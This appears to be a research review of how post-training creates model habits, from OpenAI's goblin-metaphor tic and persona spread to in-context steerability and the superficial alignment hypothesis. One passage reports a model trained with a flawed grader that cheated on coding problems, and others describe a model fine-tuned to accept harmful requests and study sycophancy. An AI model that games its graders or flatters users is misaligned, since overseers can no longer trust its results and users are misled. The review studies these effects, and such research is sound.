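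Once goblin metaphors are in the SFT data, a model can learn them without a reward. The reference model could also learn them this way, and the usual penalty for moving away from it would then do less to discourage them.

OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" when it searched GPT-5.5's SFT data. It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tics, though most uses of "frog" were legitimate. The search confirms that the data contained examples the loop could reinforce, but OpenAI did not measure how much they contributed. Its account also leaves unclear whether GPT-5.5 was trained with the Nerdy reward. GPT-5.5's training began before OpenAI found the cause, so the reward may have affected the model directly as well as through the data.

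### A goblin experiment on small models

*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), an independent study, tested part of this explanation. The researchers collected answers that mentioned a goblin in response to ordinary requests. For example, one answer to a question about the time in Perth included some ancient goblin wisdom. They used SFT to train small open models on these answers, each with a fixed system prompt, and then tested the models with other prompts.

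The table shows the percentage of answers that mentioned a goblin. The persona prompts asked the model to play a character.

| Goblin training | With the persona prompt | With other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| With a persona prompt only | 63.8 | 0.4 |
| With no system prompt only | 40.2 | 46.4 |
| With no system prompt, then with a persona prompt | 72.8 | 68.0 |

A habit learned with a persona prompt appeared mainly with that prompt, unless the model had first learned it with no system prompt. For example, training with the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt made goblins 61.9 percentage points more common with that sentence than with other prompts. But a habit learned with "You are a helpful assistant" largely spread to other prompts. After training with this prompt, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct mentioned goblins in 60.1% of answers with it and 50.5% with others.

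Zhao and colleagues think a model's personas all share a default one, so training that changes the default also changes the rest. Before training, they measured how far each prompt moved a model's internal activity from its usual state. Across four habits and 15 prompts, the habits spread less under prompts that moved this activity further, with an average correlation of 0.72 in Qwen3-4B and 0.59 in the Llama model.

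These results fit OpenAI's feedback-loop explanation better than they fit a direct spread from the Nerdy prompt. If goblin answers entered the SFT data without the Nerdy prompt attached, they would have trained the default persona, and the habit spread widely in that case. OpenAI doesn't say whether the prompt stayed attached.

Reinforcement learning may also spread habits more readily than SFT does. Zhao and colleagues used a flawed grader to train a model on coding problems, with a system prompt that described an expert programmer. With that prompt, the trained model cheated in 49.8% of its answers. It cheated in 41.8% with no system prompt and in 53.6% with a prompt that told it not to. But the training method may not explain the difference, because an expert programmer may be closer to the default persona than a nerdy mentor is.

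### Retiring the personality and banning the creatures

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblins became less common in GPT-5.4 Thinking. Retiring Nerdy removed the prompt that brought out the habit most strongly but did not change the model itself. If Nerdy still accounted for two-thirds of the mentions, its removal alone would have cut the total by about that much. The later increase in GPT-5.5 shows that retiring the personality was not enough to end the habit.

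OpenAI's staff noticed the goblins as soon as they began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex. Training was already under way, so the company added a line to the developer prompt, Codex's standing instructions to the model. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* prints the line in full. The line forbids mentioning goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and all other animals or creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* notes that the instruction appeared twice. Banning the whole category may help prevent the kind of substitution seen with character names, where Hemlock replaced Tiber.

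OpenAI published no figures on how well this worked, although it published a command for running Codex without the instruction. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* reports a small test that used OpenAI's developer interface to ask several models for a creature that starts with G, and for their favourite word that starts with G and ends with N. The table shows how many of ten answers were "goblin".

| Model | Creature, no system prompt | Creature, Codex prompt | Favourite word, no system prompt | Favourite word, Codex prompt |
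|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 5 | 1 | 8 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The Codex prompt reduced "goblin" answers in three of the four comparisons where any appeared. It increased them in the fourth, which may have been chance or an effect of naming the word, as in some of Rana's weak defaults. The creature question also included an instruction to ignore the system prompt, and the Codex prompt contains much more than the line about creatures. GPT-5.5, which the line was written for, never answered "goblin" in either condition, so these two questions can't show whether the line helped.

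These results were first taken as evidence against an origin in RLHF, but that interpretation was revised when OpenAI's explanation appeared. A habit of using goblins as metaphors may not show up when someone asks for a favourite word. Counting mentions of creatures in ordinary coding sessions, with and without the instruction, would be a better test.

Zhao and colleagues included OpenAI's line among their test prompts but reported only the average across prompts. Another of their experiments roughly indicates how well an instruction can counter a trained default. They fine-tuned a model until it accepted every harmful request in a test. Adding a system prompt with an instruction to refuse such requests reduced acceptance to 26.2%, compared with 0% for the original model.

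### Removing the reward and filtering the data

To address the causes it had identified, OpenAI also removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered creature words out of the training data. According to the company's post on X, reproduced by traeai (2026), the filter applied where creatures appeared in irrelevant contexts, so a fairy tale in the data could presumably still include a goblin. If the feedback loop is real, future models need both measures. Without the filter, a new model could learn the habit from earlier models' answers. Even with the filter, reinforcement learning could bring the habit back if the reward were unchanged.

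Both measures came too late for GPT-5.5, the last model in OpenAI's account, so the account provides no evidence that either one worked. The first model trained without the reward and on filtered data would be a useful test, especially if OpenAI reported goblin rates for each personality. Even if the rate were low, it would be hard to tell how much each measure contributed.

A developer who likes the playful style could instead try to confine it to one personality. During SFT, Zhao and colleagues penalized changes to the model's answers when there was no system prompt. They trained Qwen3-4B to mention goblins under the "helpful assistant" prompt, from which the habit had spread widely. With the penalty, the share of answers mentioning goblins under other prompts fell from 39.4% to 4.5%, while the share under the training prompt rose slightly, from 56.0% to 61.0%. OpenAI might have been able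 to use this method to keep goblins in the Nerdy personality, though it has yet to be tried on a model as large as OpenAI's.

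## Examples in the prompt that contradict the default

Users can show a model what they want by putting examples in the prompt. Someone who wants emails in their own style may find it easier to paste in five old ones than to describe the style. If that style differs from the model's default, the examples have to override it. There is some evidence that post-training makes models worse at learning from such examples, even though it makes them much better at following instructions.

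### Examples that remind and examples that inform

*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two uses of examples. In *capability elicitation*, the examples prompt the model to use an ability it already has. For instance, three film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative" show a base model that it should label the fourth, but they teach it nothing about film reviews. The single example that helped PaLM on Memo Trap probably worked this way.

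The other use depends on *in-context steerability*, a model's ability to change its output distribution to fit new information or examples in the prompt. Suppose a prompt lists the numbers 212, 208, 215 and 210 and asks for another from the same source. Pretraining could not have taught the model what this source produces, so it has to infer the range from the examples. It should spread its probability over numbers near 211 instead of favoring a popular "random" number such as 42.

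Predicting one person's survey answers poses the same problem. At first, the best guess is whatever most people say. As the prompt includes more of this person's answers, the model's predictions should move from the average toward that person's views. Sorensen and colleagues compare this to Bayesian reasoning, in which the model starts with many possible sources and uses each example to narrow them down.

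### Base models and assistants on the same tasks

To measure steerability, the researchers assembled more than 90 tasks from over 40 data sources. The tasks include flips of a biased coin, draws from a normal distribution, haiku, one viewer's film ratings and individuals' answers to opinion surveys. They compared the base and post-trained versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each prompt contained a task description and examples, up to 1,024 tokens in total. The researchers measured how well the model predicted each answer from those before it.

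To avoid penalizing the assistants for an unfamiliar format, they also tested each one with the base model's plain format and two chat formats, and kept the best result. Llama did best with plain text. Gemma and Qwen did best with a chat prompt explaining that the examples came from a process that might be random.

The table compares the post-trained models with their base models. Two rows add up to one less than the total because the published counts do.

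| Tasks | Measure | Comparisons | Better | No significant change | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steerability, fixed choices | Accuracy | 76 | 7 | 33 | 35 |
| Steerability, fixed choices (Gemma and Qwen) | Loss | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Steerability, fixed choices (Llama) | Loss | 25 | 3 | 11 | 11 |
| Steerability, free text | Loss | 144 | 2 | 25 | 117 |
| Ordinary capabilities | Accuracy | 24 | 8 | 13 | 2 |

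Two of the seven accuracy gains were on predicting which chatbot answers a person would prefer, a task close to what preference optimization teaches. The last row covers eight standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, run the same way with examples in the prompt. Accuracy on these tests mostly held steady or improved, so the assistants had not generally become worse at using examples.

### What the loss figures mean

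The *loss* measures how little probability a model gave to the answer that actually came next:

loss = −log p(actual answer | description, earlier examples).

In one test, the models predicted individuals' answers to the World Values Survey, an international study of people's beliefs. The average loss, where lower is better, was 1.50 for the base version of Gemma and 4.10 for the assistant. This means the base model typically gave the person's real answer a probability of about 22%, while the assistant gave it less than 2%.

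That sounds disastrous, but accuracy only fell from 42.1% to 40.4%. The two measures can diverge because accuracy depends only on the model's top answer, whereas the loss also depends on its confidence. Imagine a coin that lands heads 80% of the time and two models that have both learned to predict heads. Each is right 80% of the time. If the first gives heads a probability of 80%, its average loss is

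−(0.8 · ln 0.8 + 0.2 · ln 0.2) = 0.50.

If the second gives heads 99%, its average loss is 0.93, because every tail comes as a costly surprise.

Much of the increase in loss probably comes from this kind of overconfidence. On the survey, the average gap between Gemma's confidence and its accuracy grew from 1.5 percentage points in the base model to 22.3 in the assistant. The loss figures therefore partly measure the same narrowing that makes a model repeat one joke, and they overstate how much less the assistants learned from the examples than the base models did.

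The accuracy figures are better evidence of a loss of steerability, and they show a smaller and less consistent effect. In one task, predicting a person's yes-or-no judgements in a number game, all three assistants scored 1.2 to 5 points higher than their base models. Still, significant losses in accuracy were five times as common as significant gains.

### Why examples might carry less weight

Sorensen and colleagues suggest three possible causes: post-training may create expectations too strong for a few examples to override, it may focus too much on tasks with one right answer, or it may fit models too closely to particular benchmarks. They did not test any of these.

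A calculation shows how the first explanation could work. Suppose a model initially favours a usual pattern over an unusual one by 9 to 1, and each example is twice as likely under the unusual pattern. Four examples are enough to reverse its preference, because 2⁴ = 16. If post-training raises the initial odds to 1,000 to 1, it takes ten. On this account, the assistant learns just as much from each example but starts with a stronger preference for the usual pattern. Longer prompts might then close the gap, and the limit of 1,024 tokens could have hidden this effect.

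Earlier experiments with reversed labels also fit this explanation. Their examples call positive reviews "negative" and negative reviews "positive", and the model has to continue the pattern. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) compared Google's PaLM with Flan-PaLM, a version fine-tuned on instructions. The fine-tuned models were better at learning which label went with which input, but worse at following reversed labels. Instruction tuning had also made them rely more on the ordinary meanings of the words.

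Small models have difficulty with reversed labels. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that they gave the reversed label on only 51.6% of film reviews in one dataset and 52.6% in another, about what guessing would achieve. With two labels, no answer can match both the true label and the reversed one, so the models' failure to give such an answer is not evidence that they cannot learn the reversal, although the paper treats it as such. The near-chance scores are more informative, and suggest that the examples weakened the labels' usual meanings without establishing the new ones, much as Wang found when a prompt redefined a familiar word.

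### Training models to learn from examples

If post-training made the assistants less steerable, different training might reverse the effect. Sorensen and colleagues' method, Spectrum Tuning, is a form of supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Each training text has a description followed by many outputs from the same source, in random order, and the model learns to predict only the outputs. For the first output, the best it can do is spread its probability over everything that fits the description. It can then use the earlier outputs to better predict each later one.

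The researchers applied this method to the three base models and tested them on data from sources not used in training. On questions with fixed choices, the loss was lower than the base model's in 14 of 15 comparisons, and accuracy was better in three, worse in two and about the same in ten. With free text, the results matched the base model's in 28 of 33 comparisons. The method therefore mostly preserved the base models' steerability and somewhat improved their probability estimates.

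A smaller experiment gives better evidence that steerability can be restored, because it started from the assistants instead. The table shows average results relative to the standard method, which is set at 1. Lower loss and higher accuracy are better.

| Model | Loss, fixed choices | Accuracy, fixed choices | Loss, free text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.19 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Assistant | 2.62 | 0.98 | 1.30 |
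| Assistant after Spectrum Tuning | 1.08 | 1.02 | 1.05 |

The assistants made up most or all of the difference after additional training on fewer than 40,000 texts. Post-training had evidently not erased the abilities they needed for learning from examples, although the additional training may have taught them some of those abilities again.

*Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) describes an older method with a similar effect. The method fine-tunes models on examples whose labels are arbitrary symbols, so the models can't rely on what a label normally means. The resulting models followed reversed labels much better than ordinary instruction-tuned models did, even though the training included no reversed labels.

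### When a supplied text contradicts stored knowledge

A prompt can also contradict a default by supplying a text, such as a passage stating that the capital of France is Lyon. In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) tracked how often Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B followed such texts during SFT on three common instruction datasets. The tests included biographies of 500 real people with details changed, 400 questions about fictional world events, and Memo Trap.

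Reliance on the prompt rose and then fell during training. In Llama 2, the average share of answers that followed the prompt rose from about 30% to 60%, then dropped to around 35%, while scores on standard benchmarks kept improving. Accuracy on Memo Trap rose from 40% to 70% before declining. The peak came well before the model had gone through the training data once, so the decline was not caused by training too long on the same examples. Telling the model to trust the prompt over its own knowledge did not prevent the decline.

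Goyal and colleagues traced the decline to the training data by removing different kinds of example:

- Removing examples that mentioned countries or capitals did not prevent a decline on questions about capitals, so the model had not simply learned more facts that contradicted the test.
- Keeping only the examples that came with a supplied text did not prevent it either.
- Removing the quarter of examples whose answers were easiest to predict without the text almost eliminated it.

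Their explanation depends on the difference between two kinds of training example. In one example, the text states that Emmy loved playing the violin, and the model has to answer which instrument she played. The model learned nothing about Emmy in pretraining, so it has to use the text. In another, the text states the same fact about Einstein, and the model can answer from what it memorized in pretraining.

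SFT makes larger adjustments where the model's errors are larger. Early on, the model does badly on questions like the one about Emmy, so training pushes it to use the text. As those errors shrink, questions like the one about Einstein have more influence, and the model can improve on them by relying on what it already knows about the subject. At test time, the text contradicts what the model memorized, and this later adjustment makes the model more likely to answer from memory.

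The researchers proved that this happens in a very simple model with one layer, under several simplifying assumptions. If *c* is the answer in the text and *a* is the answer in memory, the quantity of interest is

M = p(c) / (p(c) + p(a)).

M rises after the first training step and falls after the second. In Llama 2, attention to the supplied text also rose then fell, but Goyal and colleagues do not claim that this caused the change in the model's answers.

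Adding training examples with altered facts helped with the altered biographies but not with Memo Trap, so a model that learns to accept false statements in one kind of text doesn't necessarily learn to give up a familiar proverb. When these examples made up 10% of the data, accuracy on an ordinary reading test fell from 76% to 62%.

By the end of SFT, Llama 2 had lost most of an early gain in following the prompt, but it still did so slightly more often than the base model. The results therefore don't show that SFT leaves a model less responsive to a supplied text than it was before. The experiments used models that are now several years old and stopped at SFT, so the effect of preference optimization and reinforcement learning on this pattern is unknown.

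*On the Loss of Context Awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) found a related problem that can occur even when the text in the prompt doesn't contradict a default. After SFT, models became worse at finding information in a text supplied by the user when the prompt used the chat format. The 2024 version reports that few examples in three instruction datasets depended on earlier text in the conversation, and it attributes the loss to models learning from this data to give the user's words less weight. Marking the examples that did depend on earlier text, and using the same marker at test time, improved performance.

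### Being told and being shown

The assistants in Sorensen's study were much better than their base models at following instructions. The table gives their scores on IFEval, the test of checkable instructions, and their accuracy in predicting answers to the World Values Survey, both in percent.

| Model | IFEval, base | IFEval, assistant | Survey, base | Survey, assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 43.6 | 80.6 | 42.1 | 40.4 |
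| Qwen3 14B | 72.6 | 87.1 | 41.1 | 40.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.6 | 79.3 | 41.6 | 39.4 |

Post-training makes a model much more likely to follow instructions in its prompt, but may make it somewhat less likely to adopt a pattern that the prompt only demonstrates. Spectrum Tuning instead made models better at adopting demonstrated patterns but not at following instructions. The Gemma model trained this way scored only 40.7% on IFEval, an instruction-following benchmark, slightly below its base model.

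Staying faithful to a supplied text and following instructions can compete in training. In *Dancing in Chains* (2024), researchers fine-tuned Vicuna-7B, a small assistant, on tasks that required faithfulness to a supplied text. It became more faithful, but its scores for following instructions fell by 37.9%. A drop remained when the researchers compared answers of similar length, so shorter answers don't fully explain it.

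Instructions, like examples, can lose influence during SFT, at least when they compete with a memorized phrase. On Memo Trap, whose instruction opposes such a phrase, Goyal and colleagues found a decline after an early gain. Assistants do follow instructions better on IFEval, but it is a weaker test because most of its instructions, such as a minimum number of words, don't oppose a strong default. But post-training seemed to help in Wang's tests, where the prompt stated a word's new meaning outright.

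### Learning to avoid a mistake

A conversation can also show a model that its usual response doesn't work. *ImplicitMemBench* (Qin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 17 post-trained models learn from such conversations, along with related abilities, using 300 short items. In some conversations, the model learns a rule that contradicts a convention, for example that a copy command takes the destination before the source. After 10 to 15 exchanges on other subjects, a new request requires the model to apply the rule. In others, nobody states a rule, but an action repeatedly leads to an error or a complaint. After two unrelated exchanges, a similar request tests whether the model avoids that action in its first response, which is the only one scored.

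Sixteen of the 17 models did better when the conversation had stated the rule, and the other did equally well either way. GPT-5 scored 75.3% with stated rules and 64.0% when it had to learn from consequences, and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 76.7% and 41.7%. This fits the distinction between being told and being shown, especially since the models had to apply the stated rules after a much longer interruption. But the tasks differed in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

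Qin and colleagues report that when models had to learn from consequences, they averaged 17.6% on tasks that required holding back a response and 75.0% on tasks that required adopting a preference. Models avoided jargon only 4% of the time after users had shown confusion at technical language, but learned to prefer a particular directory 72% of the time. Five doctoral students in computer science got every item right.

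The gap may be weaker evidence about inhibition than it appears, because some of the preferences match what a model would do anyway. In one example, requests for a web address beginning with "http" produce security warnings, while "https" works. In the test, the model is then asked for an address for the user's website. A model that learned nothing from the warnings would probably still choose "https", since that is the normal choice today.

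Some tasks that require holding back were also easy. When users had complained about unnecessary detail, GPT-4o mini kept its next answer short about 97% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4 did so every time. But the instructions for preparing these items called for a sign of hurry in the final request, which could be as direct as "short answer only". The models could therefore succeed by following that request, without learning from the complaints.

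Qin and colleagues included no base models, so the low scores can't be attributed to post-training. The models may already have been poor at inferring what to avoid from a few failures. A fairer comparison would present the same conversations as plain text to base models and the assistants trained from them, and add a version in which the user states the rule. That would show whether post-training widens the gap between following a stated rule and inferring it from examples when the default is the same in both cases.

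## Assistant habits drawn from a base model by prompting

A base model can behave much like an assistant if its prompt contains a few answers in an assistant's style. This involves no further training, so the behaviour must come from pretraining and the prompt. Post-training may therefore add little and mostly select among patterns the base model already had. If so, even a frequently repeated joke or an overused word would come from pretraining, and post-training would only have made it the default.

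### The superficial alignment hypothesis

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) presents the best-known version of this idea, the *superficial alignment hypothesis*. The hypothesis is that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which format to use with users. If so, a small number of examples should be enough to produce an assistant.

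They tested this by fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA 65B on only 1,000 requests and answers. Most came from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and the researchers wrote most of the rest in a uniform, helpful tone. On 300 test prompts, raters found the model's answers at least as good as GPT-4's 43% of the time, and at least as good as those of OpenAI's RLHF model text-davinci-003 65% of the time. The model also did better than one fine-tuned from the same base model on 52,000 examples.

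These results show how quickly a base model can learn to act as an assistant. Some of the assistant's habits may still be new, because 1,000 examples in a uniform style could teach a habit the base model didn't have.

### Counting the tokens that change

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) compared base models and assistants token by token. The assistant version of Llama 2 7B answered 1,000 requests, always choosing its most probable token. At each position, the researchers gave the base model the request and the answer so far, and checked how highly it ranked the assistant's next token.

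The base model ranked the post-trained model's chosen token first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2% of the time. The tokens it ranked lower mostly conveyed style or caution, such as "However", "Thank" and "Remember". Words that carried facts mostly stayed the same. Two other pairs of models gave similar results, and the differences were generally largest near the start of an answer.

This is good evidence that assistants get most of their facts from pretraining, but weaker evidence about defaults. The base model was always continuing text the assistant had written, so it could predict most of an answer it would never have produced by itself. A 7.8% rate of disagreement means that a 200-token answer has about 16 places where the base model would probably have written something else.

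Comparing ranks also misses changes in probability. Suppose a base model compares time to a river in 40% of samples and the assistant does so in 95%. If "river" is the top choice for both, the position counts as unchanged, although the assistant's answers are much less varied. A habit can also be very noticeable while affecting few tokens, as when a model mentions a goblin once in every answer.

### Three examples instead of training

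Lin and colleagues then tried to produce an assistant without any further training. Their prompt, called URIAL, contained general instructions and three example answers, about 1,000 tokens in all. The example answers began by engaging with the question, usually continued with a numbered list and ended with a friendly summary. GPT-4 and ChatGPT scored the model's responses from 1 to 5.

With this prompt, the base version of Mistral 7B averaged 4.63, compared with 4.44 for the assistant its developer made from it. Llama 2 70B also scored slightly higher than its assistant, 4.74 to 4.67. Llama 2 7B scored 4.33, a little below its assistant's 4.47, but it scored only 2.90 with no examples and 3.18 with examples in a plainer style.

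For the models of 2023, this was the strongest evidence that post-training only selects among habits the base model already has. But the researchers had modelled their examples on the style of ChatGPT and GPT-4, so the prompt contained the lists and friendly endings. The base models had to be able to copy that style, but they could do so without any prior tendency to use it.

The prompt also worked less well with stronger models. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) tested the URIAL prompt on MT-Bench, where each question has a follow-up and the highest score is 10. The table compares base models given that prompt with the corresponding assistants.

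| Model | First answer, base | First answer, assistant | Follow-up, base | Follow-up, assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

The first two models, which Lin and colleagues had also tested, still matched their assistants on the first answer. The newer ones did not, and they did much worse on follow-up questions, partly because the URIAL examples contain none. Adding some raised Llama 3.1 8B's follow-up score from 5.31 to 6.44, but its assistant scored 7.73.

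The examples also contributed less than they first seemed to. When the program always chose the most probable token and penalized repetition, as in the original URIAL tests, a later version of Mistral 7B scored 6.61 on first answers with no examples and 7.00 with them. Much of the assistant-like behaviour was therefore available without any demonstration, which supports the case for selection but weakens the case for this particular prompt.

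### How much information post-training adds

Critics have objected that terms such as "knowledge" and "format" are too vague to test. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace them with a length. For a task T, a target score δ and a model θ, they define

C(T, δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T when it can use θ.

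The program can contain a prompt, training examples or changes to the model's parameters. If a short program is enough, the model already contained most of what the task requires. Nobody can calculate the exact minimum length, so the researchers built many programs and used the lengths of the shortest successful ones as upper limits.

For some tasks, a program of only 151 kilobytes got strong results from a pretrained model, which supports the hypothesis. But getting the best results from a base model could take a program of megabytes or even gigabytes. After post-training, a program several orders of magnitude shorter got the same results, so post-training had evidently replaced much of what the long programs did for the base model.

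Style seems to need the least training. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) reports that training on about 100 examples removed most of the models' formatting errors, while their reasoning kept improving with more examples. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) found that simple changes to a base model made it safer and less toxic, but it still did worse than the assistant on mathematics and truthfulness.

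A short program can add a preference as easily as it can reveal one. For example, an instruction to mention goblins takes one sentence, whether or not the base model ever mentions them unprompted. This complicates applying the hypothesis to post-training habits, although it might be expected to fit them especially well because most are matters of style.

### Fewer plausible next steps

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured how many ways forward a model has at each step. If H is the total entropy of its answers to a prompt and N is their length in tokens, the *branching factor* is

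B = exp(H / N).

A model that always chooses between two equally likely tokens has a branching factor of 2, and a model with only one possible answer has a branching factor of 1. In samples of 50 answers per prompt from Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, the base models' branching factor was usually two to five times the assistants'. At the start of an answer, the difference could be as large as 12 for a base model and 1.2 for an assistant.

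Some narrowing happens without post-training. Even in base models, the branching factor usually fell as an answer went on. When the beginning of an answer was replaced with random tokens, the branching factor rose sharply and then fell again, in both base models and assistants. Post-training lowered its starting level and made the early decline steeper.

Yang and colleagues suspect that assistants narrow so early because they open with stock words such as "Sure", which lead into predictable text that the base model can also continue. To test this, they had the base version of Llama 3 70B write answers but let a small assistant, Llama 3 8B Instruct, supply a word whenever the base model's predictions were uncertain. The assistant supplied most of its words near the beginning of the answer, and the branching factor then fell towards an assistant's level.

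This fits the idea that the base model already contained the narrow paths. But it doesn't test prompting alone, because a post-trained model supplied the words and could do so more than once. It also supplied them where the base model had the most options, which would reduce the branching factor even if the words had nothing to do with an assistant's style. A cleaner test would give the base model a fixed opening such as "Sure" and compare the result with that of an equally common opening from ordinary prose.

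Another of their results supports selection more directly. On science and mathematics questions, with five worked examples in the prompt, the base version of Llama 3 70B got 78.0% right and the assistant 78.5%. When both models sampled more freely, the base model fell to 63.5% and the assistant only to 75.9%. Post-training seems mainly to have made the model more consistent in giving right answers it could already produce.

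### Reinforcement learning that picks one format

Most studies use base models whose exact training data is unknown outside the company that trained them. Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Echo Chamber* by pretraining their own small models, with 150 million and 1 billion parameters. The training data included general mathematical text and up to three collections of solved problems, each with a recognizable format. TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 gave solutions in two different styles of code, and OpenMathInstruct2 gave them in ordinary language.

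The researchers then used RLVR on school mathematics problems. Correct answers earned the same reward in any format, but one format displaced the others, usually within the first pass through the problems.

Models did not always settle on the format they had used most at the start. One of the smaller models began with 62% of its answers in the OpenMathInstruct1 style and 28% in the TinyGSM style, but ended up using TinyGSM almost exclusively. With twice as much OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining, the starting shares were similar, but the model settled on OpenMathInstruct1. Its overall accuracy fell, because TinyGSM answers had been more accurate at the start. A larger model trained on all three collections settled on ordinary language, which had been its rarest format and was less accurate than TinyGSM.

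Reinforcement learning can therefore turn one pretrained pattern into a strong default, but the base model's most common pattern doesn't reliably predict which one. Reinforcement learning can also make a model consistent in details that don't affect the reward. For example, a model pretrained only on TinyGSM at first used both single and double quotation marks around the descriptions in its programs, then settled on one kind.

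These experiments show that selection can produce a default, but they don't rule out other effects of post-training. The researchers had put all three formats into the pretraining data, and the reward did not encourage a fourth. The models also improved at mathematics itself. One of the larger models went from 33.4% to 43.6% on harder problems that were not part of the reinforcement learning, a gain that is difficult to explain by a change of format alone.

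### Repeated sentences that base models don't share

If post-training only selected whole patterns from pretraining, a base model should show the same patterns, though less often. But in *Predicting vs. Acting*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) sampled 100 answers to each of 80 prompts from base models and from models trained with RLHF, and found a kind of repetition in the RLHF models that seems to be missing from the base models.

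Base models normally give more varied answers than RLHF models, so the researchers compensated with *nucleus sampling*, which draws only from the most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total. With a total of 0.7 for base models and 0.9 for RLHF models, both produced a similar variety of short word sequences.

The RLHF models still repeated themselves more. On average, the most common ten-word sequence for a prompt appeared in 60% of their answers, almost twice the base models' rate. A quarter of the RLHF models' answers shared a 25-word sequence, about the length of a sentence.

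Li and colleagues then aligned the answers with a program developed for comparing biological sequences. They looked for *anchor spans*, passages of at least 30 characters that appeared at the same point in at least a fifth of the answers. When asked to explain gene editing, the RLHF version of Llama 2 70B repeated several anchor spans word for word and in the same order, with more varied text between them, while the base version's answers had none.

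Verbatim repetition is not a reliable sign of text memorized in pretraining. A model repeats the ending of a proverb because it memorized the proverb, but it can repeat an anchor span because post-training made one way of organizing an answer much more likely than the others.

*Predicting vs. Acting* proposes that fixed passages help a model write long answers by making the later parts easier to predict. This is speculative, and a general narrowing of the model's outputs could produce the same passages without that benefit. The RLHF models had also been through SFT, so the comparison doesn't show which stage produced the passages.

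Other results in the study better support selection. Li and colleagues trained simple programs to predict upcoming tokens from a model's internal activity. A base model's activity predicted the RLHF model's text better than the RLHF model's activity predicted the base model's text. The researchers take this as a sign that RLHF concentrates a model on part of what the base model could already write.

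That concentration made RLHF models worse than base models at predicting text by other writers, including examples of chatbot conversations, and further training on the same kind of text did not close the gap. *BehaviorBox* (2025) later found a similar loss in other Llama and OLMo models. However, the post-trained OLMo model was better at predicting words in set phrases such as "have a word with", so post-training can improve prediction of familiar wording while weakening prediction overall.

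### One base model, several sets of habits

Training several assistants from one base model is another way to separate the two sources. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) did this for sycophancy, the tendency to go along with a wrong opinion. It recorded which questions each model gave in on and compared models with different post-training.

An assistant's own DPO checkpoint best predicted where the finished assistant would give in. An assistant post-trained differently from the same base model was a much worse predictor, and the base model was the worst. Results varied more for models trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, where the base model predicted between a third and nearly all of the final pattern.

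These different patterns can still come from a shared mechanism. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* found that the base and assistant versions of Llama 3.1 8B share seven of the ten attention heads that do most to bring a user's opinion into the answer. The mechanism for agreeing with a user may come from pretraining, with post-training having more influence over when the model agrees.

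### Assistant text in the pretraining data

All these comparisons use the base model to show what pretraining alone produces, but its training data may already include text written by AI assistants. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) notes that nobody can rule this out for recent base models such as Llama and Mistral, and uses OpenAI's older davinci-002 as a relatively clean alternative.

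*Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's report on its OLMo-3 models, documents the practice in detail. After the main part of pretraining, the models go through *midtraining*, a shorter stage on 100 billion tokens of selected text. The result still counts as a base model, but about 6% of the midtraining data is instructions with answers, including examples from the SFT data for an earlier assistant, Tülu 3. Another 8% or so is written reasoning, much of it from models such as QwQ and Gemini.

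The developers included this material to prepare the model for post-training. In one trial, it also raised the base model's average score on a set of standard tests from 48.8 to 50.7.

Assistant text influenced the main part of pretraining as well. The developers chose web pages using a program trained to recognize good text. Its positive examples included two large collections of chatbot conversations. The pages it rated highest could appear in the training data up to seven times. Pages written by people may therefore have been more likely to enter the data if they resembled a chatbot's answer.

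A base model can easily pick up an assistant's habits from such data. In a small trial, when the Tülu 3 examples kept the markers that separate turns in a chat, the base model began to write those markers in its own answers. Its score on the GSM8K mathematics test fell from 49.43 to 0, mainly because the scoring program could no longer read the answers. The developers removed the markers and kept the conversations.

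Karouzos and colleagues measured lost variety starting from OLMo-3's base model. If midtraining had already narrowed some answers, their figures understate the total effect of assistant-style training. A habit that appears in this base model could also have come from another company's post-training.

The problem is worse for other models whose pretraining data is secret. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), some models improved on mathematics tests even when reinforcement learning rewarded them at random. This would make sense if the base model had already trained on very similar problems. The unknown contents of Qwen's pretraining data therefore complicated many early studies of reinforcement learning.

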